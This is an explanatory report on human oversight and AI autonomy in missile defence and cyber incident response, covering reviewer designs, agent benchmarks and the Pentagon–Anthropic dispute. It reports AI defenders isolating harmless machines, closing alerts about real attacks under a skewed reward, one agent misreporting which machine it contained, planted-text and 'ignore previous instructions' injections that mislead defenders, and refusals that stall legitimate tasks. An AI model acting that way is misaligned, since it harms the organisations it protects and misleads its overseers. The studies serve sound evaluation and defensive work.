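*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch errors in work that looks finished. Thirty-six people oversaw an AI agent that wrote short computer programs. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 tasks. When they failed to fix it, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

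These people had minutes rather than seconds, and spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Their alertness also wore off quickly. They caught half of the hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small and an air-defence operator's work is very different, but a crew might go months without a visible failure to keep it alert.

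### Six ways to involve a person

A commander can put a reviewer before the action, after it, or in training.

| Design | If the person does nothing | Can reduce | Can increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | No action | Wrong actions | Missed attacks |
| Veto window | The action goes ahead | Delays and missed attacks | Wrong actions |
| Second independent channel | A rule decides | Wrong actions, if both must agree | Missed attacks |
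| Forced pause | The action waits | Hasty acceptance | Missed attacks |
| Sampled review afterwards | The action stands | Repeated mistakes | Staff workload |
| Drills with planted errors | The trainer records a failure | Overlooked errors | Correct actions blocked |

Approval and veto differ most when the reviewer is too busy to answer. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier calculation answers only 60% of the time, and ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the system acts only when the reviewer approves, it withholds about six of the ten wrong actions but also about 426 of the 990 correct ones. If it acts unless the reviewer vetoes in time, it withholds about two wrong actions and 30 correct ones. The experiments with cadets, clinicians and drone overseers did not compare the two, so the case for either rests mainly on this arithmetic and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

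Approval works better when the software leaves the reviewer more time to think. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers working inside a security operations centre built an AI assistant that collected evidence from several systems and drafted a report, and the analyst made the final decision. Over four months, experienced analysts could choose whether to use it. This is a sensible division of work, but voluntary use by experienced staff is weak evidence that analysts catch more of an AI's mistakes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how different confidence displays affect security analysts' decisions, especially when one kind of mistake is more serious than another.

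A second independent channel has the best theoretical case. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that when a person and an AI both look for hazards, a hazard gets through only if both miss it. If the person finds 80% of hazards, the AI finds 70%, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 6%. This works when either one can raise the alert, as with smoke alarms, but a commander may want both to agree before firing a missile. If two channels mistake 1% and 5% of friendly aircraft for missiles, again with independent errors, requiring agreement cuts the share to 0.05%. But if they also miss 2% and 5% of real missiles, the battery fails to fire at 6.9% of them.

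As with backup software, the benefit of a human check depends on the person and the AI making different mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work in which a second person searching the same images helped little, because both people tended to miss the same rare targets.

A forced pause gives people a chance to reconsider. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for this kind of deliberate friction because people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. But the evidence for pauses is mixed. Mastrianni and colleagues report that delaying the AI's advice, or making people answer first, can make them less likely to accept good advice as well as bad. Chen and Howe report that making people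 search for longer did not reduce the number of rare targets they missed in difficult searches. A five-second pause would use up almost a third of a crew's 16 seconds, but makes more sense before an analyst disconnects a hospital's network.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards removes the time pressure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this kind of oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks, from stopping a single action as it happens. By the 3/n rule, if 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewers have to check about 300 at random to be 95% sure of including at least one mistake. They can then correct the software or the rules, but it is too late to stop an interceptor that has already launched.

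Feedback from such reviews may also make people more alert. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Every group saw its results, so some of that gain may have come from practice. But feedback can backfire when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which telling people after every image whether they were right made them less willing to report a target, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing there.

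Drills avoid that difficulty by making errors common for a while. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tried seven remedies for overlooked targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms. Chen and Howe added extra targets to a simulated cancer search, so that 44% of the images contained one instead of 4%. People found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without.

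Drills can make review do more harm than good if they also lead reviewers to block more correct actions. Suppose drills raise the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops from 30% to 50%, but also raise the share of correct actions blocked from 5% to 15%. If ten in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as blocking a correct one, review prevents 60 units of harm and causes about 50 before the drills. After them, it prevents 100 and causes about 149. Trainers therefore need to plant correct recommendations that look suspicious as well as wrong ones that look plausible, and score crews on both. They also need to repeat the drills often, because Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. Planting false tracks on a live battery would be reckless, since a crew might fire at one or dismiss a real missile as a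 drill.

### Safeguard or scapegoat?

Critics of human approval argue that it often protects the institution rather than the public. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. In the drone study, Faas and colleagues also warn that an overseer with no real choice could become a scapegoat. If an operator presses "approve" after three seconds, investigators can trace the approval to that person, even if no operator could have spotted the error.

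Defenders of review reply that a safeguard does not have to be perfect. Gaube and colleagues also describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against AI's failures. A reviewer who stops three of ten mistaken shots at airliners could save hundreds of lives. The calculation supports this argument when taking a wrong action does much more harm than blocking a correct one, but only if the reviewer catches some errors in the time available.

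With about 5 seconds for each object, as in a raid of ten missiles with convincing decoys, the critics are probably right. Seven seconds was enough for cadets to compare a clear picture with a list of three features, but the crew would have to make a harder judgement a hundred times in a row. With 16 seconds, either side could be right, because a crew can catch the error at a glance if it already knows a friendly jet is due but has no time to start making enquiries. With 9 minutes to judge one warhead in space, or 23 minutes to contain an average intruder, the defenders have the better case because there is time to check another sensor or phone someone. The programming experiment suggests that even ten minutes can be too little if people only repeat the checks the software has already passed.

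Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were cadets looking at pictures. The 30% and 5% in the calculation are therefore guesses for any real battery. A commander can replace them with measurements by planting errors in realistic exercises and counting how many the crew catches. If a well-trained crew catches almost none in 16 seconds, it makes little sense to blame the operator who approves a real mistake, when the people who chose the threshold, the default and the rules had far longer to think about them.

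## How well do AI systems contain cyberattacks on their own?

A security team can let software act alone when no reviewer could answer in time, because the team can usually reconnect a machine that was isolated by mistake. Researchers have begun to measure how AI systems act in this role, mostly in simulated networks. The systems usually find the intruder, but they also cut off harmless machines and close alerts about real attacks. In one test, several of them did more harm to the organisation than ignoring the attacker would have.

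### Forty simulated incidents

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests four language models by giving each an analyst's tools and a simulated intruder to stop. Each incident starts with a phishing email. The intruder then uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reads data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the intruder, but a fixed program keeps it to these stages. The intruder keeps advancing while the defending model investigates. The defender has 15 steps, and at each one it can search the logs, read an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset an account or submit its final report.

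Each model faced 40 incidents. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all of them, starting at step 4 on average, and took at least one wrong action in 33 (82.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at step 10.6 on average and took at least one wrong action in 18 (45%). Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. Their mistakes were extra actions, such as also blocking the company's own billing site.

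A follow-up post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), added four models in February. In the table, "checked first" is the share of containment actions that the model took after fetching trusted evidence about the specific machine, domain or account affected.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, if it acted | First action (step) | Checked first |
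|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 | 43% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 62% | 4.3 | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 10.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 98% | 7.8 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 93% | 9.8 | 72% |

The 82.5% is the share of incidents with at least one wrong action, not the share of actions that were wrong. GPT-5.2 took about three wrong actions for every seven right ones, and Opus 4.6 about four for every five. Every incident contained a real attack, although the follow-up post describes the figures as incidents the models "should have left alone".

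Much of Sonnet 4.5's apparent restraint was inaction. In 15 incidents, it investigated and submitted a report but contained nothing, and the intruder reached the final stage each time. It took a wrong action in 15 fewer incidents than GPT-5.2, but contained nothing in 15 more. If one correct action is enough to stop the intruder, Sonnet 4.5 is the better defender only where a wrong action does more harm than an uncontained attack, which is probably not the case for most office laptops.

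When GPT-5.2 took wrong actions, it tended to isolate the machine an intruder would typically move to next and to block domains whose names suggested billing or personnel. Barnes thinks the model was applying what it had learned in training about typical attacks instead of looking at the evidence from the incident. Making a model check before it acts may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 checked more often than any other model and still took a wrong action in 37 of 40 incidents.

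With only forty incidents, GPT-5.2's true rate could be from about 67% to 93%, and Sonnet 4.5's from about 29% to 62%. The simulation covers one common kind of intrusion, runs no real malware and has no human defenders for comparison. The test settings may also have hurt some models' performance. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), answers were limited to 600 tokens, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did no separate reasoning before they answered. The published results stop in February 2026, so they don't cover models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

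The models acted less often in early versions of the simulation, where the evidence had no realistic labels showing its source. This suggests that a company testing a model on crude examples might wrongly conclude that it was cautious.

### Faster containment, fewer attacks stopped

Software can also fail by classifying a real attack as harmless. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a 200-person company, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. The simulation mixed 26 kinds of attack with legitimate work that resembled them. Conventional software combined suspicious signals into alerts, and a language model then classified each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review.

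Canale then used the verdicts from a run with 73 attacks to compare ways of responding. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Under the automatic policy, the software isolated the machine or account at once if the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if the model classified it as benign, and sent the rest to a person. This policy contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and cut the reviewers' work from 76 alerts a day to 6.

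The faster policy stopped fewer attacks because the model closed alerts about real attacks. The conventional software had raised alerts for only 39 of the 73 attacks, so neither policy could have contained more than 39. When Canale tested two Gemini models on the same run, one left 12 of those 39 attacks with no open alert and the other left 17, so nobody would have looked at those attacks again.

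A company could therefore keep the speed and miss fewer attacks by letting the model isolate machines but not close alerts. But it would lose most of the labour savings. The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, so if each action dealt with one alert, people would review about 60 alerts a day instead of 6.

The medians also make the automatic policy look better than it was. In the human-review case, 16 of the 32 attacks were contained within 28.7 minutes, about the average breakout time. The automatic policy contained only 17 in total, so its advantage was limited to attacks that do their damage sooner. The human times also came from an assumed distribution of review delays, not from measurements of analysts at work.

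About 2 of the 16 daily actions were wrongful, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this to 1.3 of 14, so the wrongful share fell only from about one in eight to one in eleven. A higher threshold helps little when the stated confidence is unreliable. One of the two Gemini models had a Brier score of 0.25, the same as always answering 50%, and the other scored 0.18 (lower is better).

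The ratio of correct to wrongful actions would probably be much worse at a real company. The simulated company faced about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and ordinary work stayed the same, the software would take about one correct action a week and still take two wrongful ones a day.

### Rules around the model

Canale also tried limiting what the model could decide. In the simplest version, the model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the conventional software had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. With the smaller Gemini model, this rule caught 6 of the 17 attacks that would otherwise have been missed, but it also added 4.6 false alarms a day.

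A fuller version worked better. The most severe signals, and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, bypassed the model and went straight to analysts. The conventional software also linked evidence across related accounts and machines, so one attack usually produced several alerts. Over three runs, including the earlier one with 73 attacks, this version detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of those detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answers, and only 25 depended on Gemini 4. The model filtered out none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8.

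The perfect record did not hold on three new runs, generated after the design was finalised, in which Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The rules also missed attacks that the conventional software failed to detect. That software detected 88% of attacks of the kinds its designers had tuned it for and 17% of other kinds. These figures count the attacks that reached an analyst, so they don't show how many the company would have contained, or how quickly.

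Still, the comparison is good evidence for fixed rules. Much of the improvement came from giving the model better alerts. In one run, with the same number of false alarms, analysts saw 37% of attacks when Gemini 4 filtered a simpler detector's alerts and 67% when it filtered the better detector's alerts.

### What the scores reward

Both researchers also trained small models on their own scores, and neither got a reliable defender.

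In OpenSec, a defender gains a point for each correct containment action and loses half a point for each wrong one, up to one point per type of action. It loses nothing for failing to contain the attack. Suppose one of ten machines is compromised. Isolating all ten gains 1 point and loses 1, the same as isolating the compromised machine and two others, because wrong isolations after the second carry no further penalty. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of wrong actions among the original four models, but also the lowest total score.

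Barnes trained a model with 4 billion parameters on these points. After training, it acted in 75% of incidents, took a wrong action in 70% and correctly contained something in 47.5%. Training on this score was therefore not enough to produce restraint. The experiment does not show how much the training changed the model's behaviour, because Barnes compared the trained model with Sonnet 4.5 rather than with the same model before training.

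Canale's reward pushed in the other direction, towards closing alerts. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an alert about an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are:

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

review: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns a higher expected reward whenever the probability of an attack is below 0.4. A model that learned this perfectly would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. That is far too risky if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, because the company should then act once the chance reaches 4.8%.

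After this stage of training, the models wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about kinds of attack they had never seen, depending on the training run, up from 36% before it. Canale suspects the reward caused the increase but could not prove it, because making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large helped in one run and not in another. All the trained models also gave every answer a confidence of 90%, so a rule based on confidence could not separate good answers from bad ones.

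### When doing nothing is cheaper

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested incident response agents on a cyber range, a working computer network built for exercises. The range, run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, was more realistic than Barnes's or Canale's simulation. It had 37 virtual machines, simulated employees who sent emails and opened files, and software that attacked the network for two hours at a time.

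The defending agents were neural networks, not language models, and had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Every 30 seconds they could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait. The researchers added up a penalty for each machine while the intruder controlled it or the defender kept it out of service. They ran 134 two-hour episodes with agents, then gave the same task to five people experienced in reading logs. The table shows average total penalties with simulated employees present, where lower is better.

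| Defender | Attacker who explores widely | Attacker heading for the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule: act on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the attacker heading for the payroll server, using any of the agents caused more total harm than doing nothing. The agents reduced the harm from the attack, the best of them from 2,883 to 1,655, but that agent's own shutdowns and blocks added 4,157 in harm. Harm from the attack would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily for this agent to be worth using. The same agent was worth using against the attacker who explored widely and took over more machines.

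The people did far better than the agents because they rarely acted on false alarms. The sample was only five people, three facing one attacker and two facing the other, but the gap was large. The service lost through their actions was about 800 to 1,100, compared with 4,157 to 12,456 for the agents and the fixed rule. Two hours is also a long time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would do against an intruder who needs only minutes.

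The agents had no command to reconnect a machine, so an early mistake kept adding to the damage. An ordinary security team could have limited it. Training on imperfect data helped considerably. The better of the two trained agents had trained with a 1% rate of false alarms and misses, and it chose to wait 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the other.

Nyberg and colleagues also describe faults that a simpler simulation would probably have hidden. Their first version of the blocking command also cut machines off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on them. Simulated employees switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, and the agent carried on as if they had worked. For a while the defenders seemed excellent because the attacking software had stopped working, which the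 researchers discovered when they compared the results with those from doing nothing.

### From alert to action

An AI system's response time depends heavily on what it has to produce. In Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild's *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a small trained neural network chooses how to investigate suspicious logins, and a language model explains the result to an analyst. The median time from the first warning sign to a recommendation was 6.33 seconds. Detecting a burst of logins took 2.31 seconds, examining the surrounding network and choosing a step took less than 0.2 seconds, and writing the explanation took 3.78 seconds, or 60% of the total.

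According to the paper's abstract, the 6.3 seconds include human approval, but the paper's breakdown of the timings stops when the recommendation appears on the screen. The time the analyst spends reading and thinking is therefore additional. The alarm is triggered only by 25 logins from one machine within 10 seconds, so a slower intruder would not set it off, however fast the remaining steps were.

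The language-model agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) is among the slower systems. It took 20 minutes on average to produce a plan of five actions, which leaves little or no time before an average intruder moves from the first compromised machine to others. The laboratory system in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took about 33 seconds per alert. It used fixed rules to choose the response and a language model only to explain it. If the model failed or gave an unusable answer, the system used a prewritten text and left the chosen response unchanged.

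Language models are better at recognising attacks than at dismissing false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases based on real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms. If ten of every 1,000 alerts were real, it would confirm nearly all ten along with about 263 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its confirmed attacks would be real. The test measured judgement, not containment, but in that case a company that isolated a machine after every confirmation would mostly isolate machines that were not under attack.

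AI systems can identify a threat and still fail to contain it. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 language models on compromised machines and found that they reliably identified the problems flagged by alerts, but struggled to look for further problems and to repair the damage completely. In an example from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), one AI agent in a team correctly identified the compromised machine but told the lead agent that it had contained a different one. The lead agent replied that it could not authorise a change of target.

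Companies already use such systems on live networks. *Agentic ARP Product Session* (2026), a presentation by the security vendor ReliaQuest, says that more than 70% of the company's customers use AI to contain threats and that the average time to contain them has fallen by about 80%. Neither number measures how often the software cut off something harmless, nor does Microsoft's figure for malware removed under full automation.

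Customers can choose whether the product acts when an incident first opens, during the investigation, or after a verdict of malicious. The earliest option gives the fastest response but relies only on the original alert. The product can also reverse an action when the verdict changes, for instance by restoring an account after an analyst closes the incident as a false alarm.

### Evidence written by the intruder

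An AI defender has to read material that an intruder wrote, including emails, file names and commands. The intruder can use this material to make an attack look like routine maintenance, or to make the company's own systems look compromised so that the defender shuts them down.

An intruder might plant a false security warning that names the company's payroll site as dangerous. If the defender acts on it and blocks the site, the intruder has stopped staff from being paid without breaking into the payroll system. An intruder can also trigger a block without writing anything, by imitating the signs of an attack. Fixed rules can be exploited too, since if a rule locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner.

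Every OpenSec incident contained planted text. Barnes counted the text as successful when the model took an action that used a name found only in that text. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions succeeded in at most 7.5% of incidents. Text disguised as ordinary security material succeeded in 15% to 45%, depending on the model. The newer Claude models were easier to mislead with disguised text, which succeeded in 45% of incidents with Opus 4.6 and 42.5% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 20% with Sonnet 4.5.

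Canale tested whether attackers could hide their activity from AI models that review security alerts. Fixed phrases ordering the model to treat an alert as harmless almost never worked. An adaptive attacker did better by writing a plausible excuse for the activity, seeing the verdict and trying again. The smaller Gemini model had already closed 19 of 46 attacks as harmless without any such text, and within eight attempts the attacker got it to close 56% of the others. Gemini 4 closed 17% of the remaining attacks after one attempt, and the share was no higher after four. Telling a model to treat the text as data and not as instructions gives little protection here, because the excuse misleads the model without giving it any instructions.

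The rules around the model helped. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the complete system and failed each time. The attacker twice fooled Gemini 4 into closing the targeted alert, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven cases are too few to show that this will usually work, but the principle is sound, because an intruder who controls the file names on one machine may have no control over a firewall's records.

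Companies can also limit the damage from a successful trick. Huynh and colleagues' system has a list of protected addresses that it must not block, and it checks the list when an alert arrives and again just before acting. A cap on the number of actions would also help. If the software may isolate no more than five laptops an hour, an attacker who plants false evidence can take only that many out of service. But a real attack may spread to 50 machines in an hour, so somebody has to be available to raise the cap.

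### What can the defender undo?

How much a wrong action costs depends partly on how easily the company can reverse it.

| Action | How to undo it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow a machine's traffic | Remove the limit | A few minutes of someone's work |
| Isolate one laptop | Reconnect it | The employee's time while offline |
| Revoke every password and access key | Issue new ones to every person and program | Hours of work across the organisation |
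| Act on someone else's network | Often impossible from outside | Whatever the owner was using it for |

Slowing traffic does the least harm if the alarm is false, but it may not stop the attack. It is most useful for giving an analyst time to investigate, for instance by making a large data theft take an hour instead of ten minutes. It does little against an intruder who needs to send only one short command.

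Revoking every credential requires much stronger evidence of an attack than isolating one laptop. Suppose a company of 1,000 people would lose 1,000 hours of work to an intrusion, and either action would stop it. Isolating one laptop for 20 minutes wastes a third of an hour, so by the earlier formula it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 0.03%. Revoking every credential and locking all 1,000 people out for two hours wastes 2,000 hours, which raises the threshold to 67%.

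Revoking every credential is also hard to reverse safely. Restoring the old passwords may let the intruder back in. Programs use stored passwords too, so backups and payments can fail until someone replaces each password, and the administrators who would have to do this may be locked out themselves. If the company knows which accounts the intruder has used, it can avoid much of the damage by revoking only those accounts' credentials.

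Vallabhaneni and colleagues let their software take reversible actions on its own after a second AI agent has checked the evidence, but a person must approve irreversible ones. The software must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes. They also require approval for disconnecting a machine, although reconnecting it takes one command. Waiting for approval suits a hospital's servers but would be too slow for most laptops.

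Someone also has to notice that an action was wrong before reversing it. Huynh and colleagues put time limits on their blocks, so a mistaken block ends even if everyone forgets about it. But a block that expires before anyone investigates can also let a real intruder back in. A company could renew blocks automatically on less important machines and alert an analyst before blocks on other machines expire.

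Mistakes made on someone else's network are the hardest to repair. The computer sending the attack often belongs to another victim, such as a clinic whose server the intruder has taken over. A defender who shuts that server down from outside cannot see what else it was doing, cannot reliably switch it back on, and may not know whom to call.

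## What does alignment require beyond accuracy, and do language models meet it?

Software that stops an attack by shutting down a clinic's server may be accurate but badly aligned. A system is aligned if it pursues what the people in charge of it want. That is too vague to test, but for a defensive system it comes down to four demands that engineers can test. The system must:

1. optimise what its commander wants protected
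2. stay within its authority
3. report its uncertainty and its own actions truthfully
4. neither refuse nor stall on a legitimate defensive task

### The city and the desert

Suppose a battery has one interceptor left and two missiles are coming, one towards a city and one towards empty desert. The interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting either. If engineers score the software on how many missiles it intercepts, both choices have the same expected score of 0.8. If the desert missile is slightly easier to hit, the software will choose that one. Better accuracy would not change its choice, because it has already classified both missiles correctly and predicted where both will land.

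Engineers can fix this by counting the value of what each missile threatens, as in the earlier assignment of two interceptors. But those values may also not match what the commander wants. Software that counts only residents will protect a town of 3,000 rather than an airbase of 2,000, even if the airbase has the only radar that can detect the next wave of missiles.

Engineers can test whether the software meets this demand by showing it pairs of raids that are identical except for which missile is heading for the city. The software should switch targets every time. If it makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen pairs, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such pairs. Language models that isolate harmless machines along with the infected one have a similar problem, because they stop the intruder but disrupt the work they were supposed to protect.

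### Limits, reports and refusals

To test whether software stays within its authority, testers have to give it a reason to exceed that authority. Suppose a battery has permission to fire at ballistic missiles but not at aircraft, and the software detects an aircraft about to bomb the base. Firing would improve the software's score, but it should pass the decision to a person. Testers should also look for indirect breaches, such as relabelling the aircraft as a missile. A separate program in the launcher can reject forbidden commands, which helps even if the main software is badly aligned. But if that program relies on the main software's labels, it will accept a command to fire at an aircraft labelled as a missile.

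Engineers can test whether the software reports truthfully by secretly making some commands fail and comparing its report with the equipment's own log. An analyst who reads that a laptop has been isolated will move on to the next alert, so a false report may give the intruder hours. Truthful reporting also includes admitting uncertainty, and some leading language models guess at high rates instead, which is a bad sign.

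Testers have to count refusals and late answers as well as unauthorised actions, because software that never acts can't exceed its authority. Even a low refusal rate adds up over a long task. If a model refuses 1% of requests and an investigation takes ten, almost 10% of investigations will stall. Legitimate and illegitimate requests can look alike. An analyst who asks how a piece of malware spreads may use the same words as someone who wants to spread it. Testers therefore need pairs of similar requests, one within the system's authority and one outside it, and should count mistakes on both.

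### Would the Pentagon have to call?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concerned who sets a model's limits and whether the model might refuse a task during an operation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

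The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about a later conversation. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

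The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* gives a defence official's version, in which the weapon was an intercontinental missile and the meeting took place in January. The official summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. In a declaration to the court in March, Michael dated the meeting to 4 December and said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

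Anthropic said it was "patently false" that Amodei had told officials to ask permission. A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the company's proposed terms would have let its models support missile defence. People familiar with Anthropic's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. In February, Amodei told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

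Michael's own account on the All-In podcast partly supports Anthropic. He said he gave the company his 90-second scenario of a Chinese hypersonic missile. SecurityWeek reports that he said Anthropic offered an exception for that case, and another when he asked about a swarm of drones. He objected that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

The two accounts may be compatible, because Anthropic could have offered a written exception for missile defence while expecting a call about uses that no exception covered. The public accounts don't establish what Amodei said.

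Michael was right that calling a company during an attack would be unworkable when there may be only seconds to decide. But lawyers could agree a written exception long before an attack, so no call would be needed. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce the terms through the software or see directly how the Pentagon used it. An officer who ignored the terms might have broken a contract, but Claude would have kept running unless its training led it to refuse.

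### Two courts and two answers

After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the Pentagon became more worried that a model might refuse a request. Anthropic had asked Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the raid had used the model. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work, so the Pentagon had nothing to replace it with.

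On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label the same day, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

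Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it. She found no evidence that Anthropic could see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. She also pointed out that, the day after Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed the company to say "we are very close here". Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

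On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. They noted that the model's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

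The two courts were partly looking at different dangers. Lin's findings are strong evidence against the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, and the government later moved away from that argument. But a model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone interfering. Lin describes a 2025 case in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that a government customer may discover a refusal only when it needs the answer, but it doesn't show how often Claude would refuse a missile crew, because the military used a separate version with fewer restrictions.

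The label remains in force under the law that the Washington court considered. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the government.

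Anthropic might not regain the military work even if it wins. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. Other parts of the government had kept talking to the company. Lin's order describes talks about using Anthropic's Mythos model in defensive cybersecurity, and cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

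### Is it fit, and who decides?

The dispute combined two questions: whether a model is fit to control an interceptor, which depends on test results, and who may decide to use it, which depends on law and contracts. A model could be too slow for the task even if its contract allows every lawful use, and passing every test wouldn't authorise it to fire.

Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In an email to Michael in January, he said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. His opinion carries some weight because he was telling a customer that his own product couldn't do the job. But a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit, and his opinion is weaker evidence than published failure rates would be.

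It is also unclear why Anthropic would let the Pentagon use its models to automate missile defence if they are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. One possible reason is that a mistaken shot in space usually does less harm than a drone that kills the wrong person, but this does not apply to a missile battery near an airport. Permission to use Claude in missile defence is therefore not evidence that it could safely control the shots.

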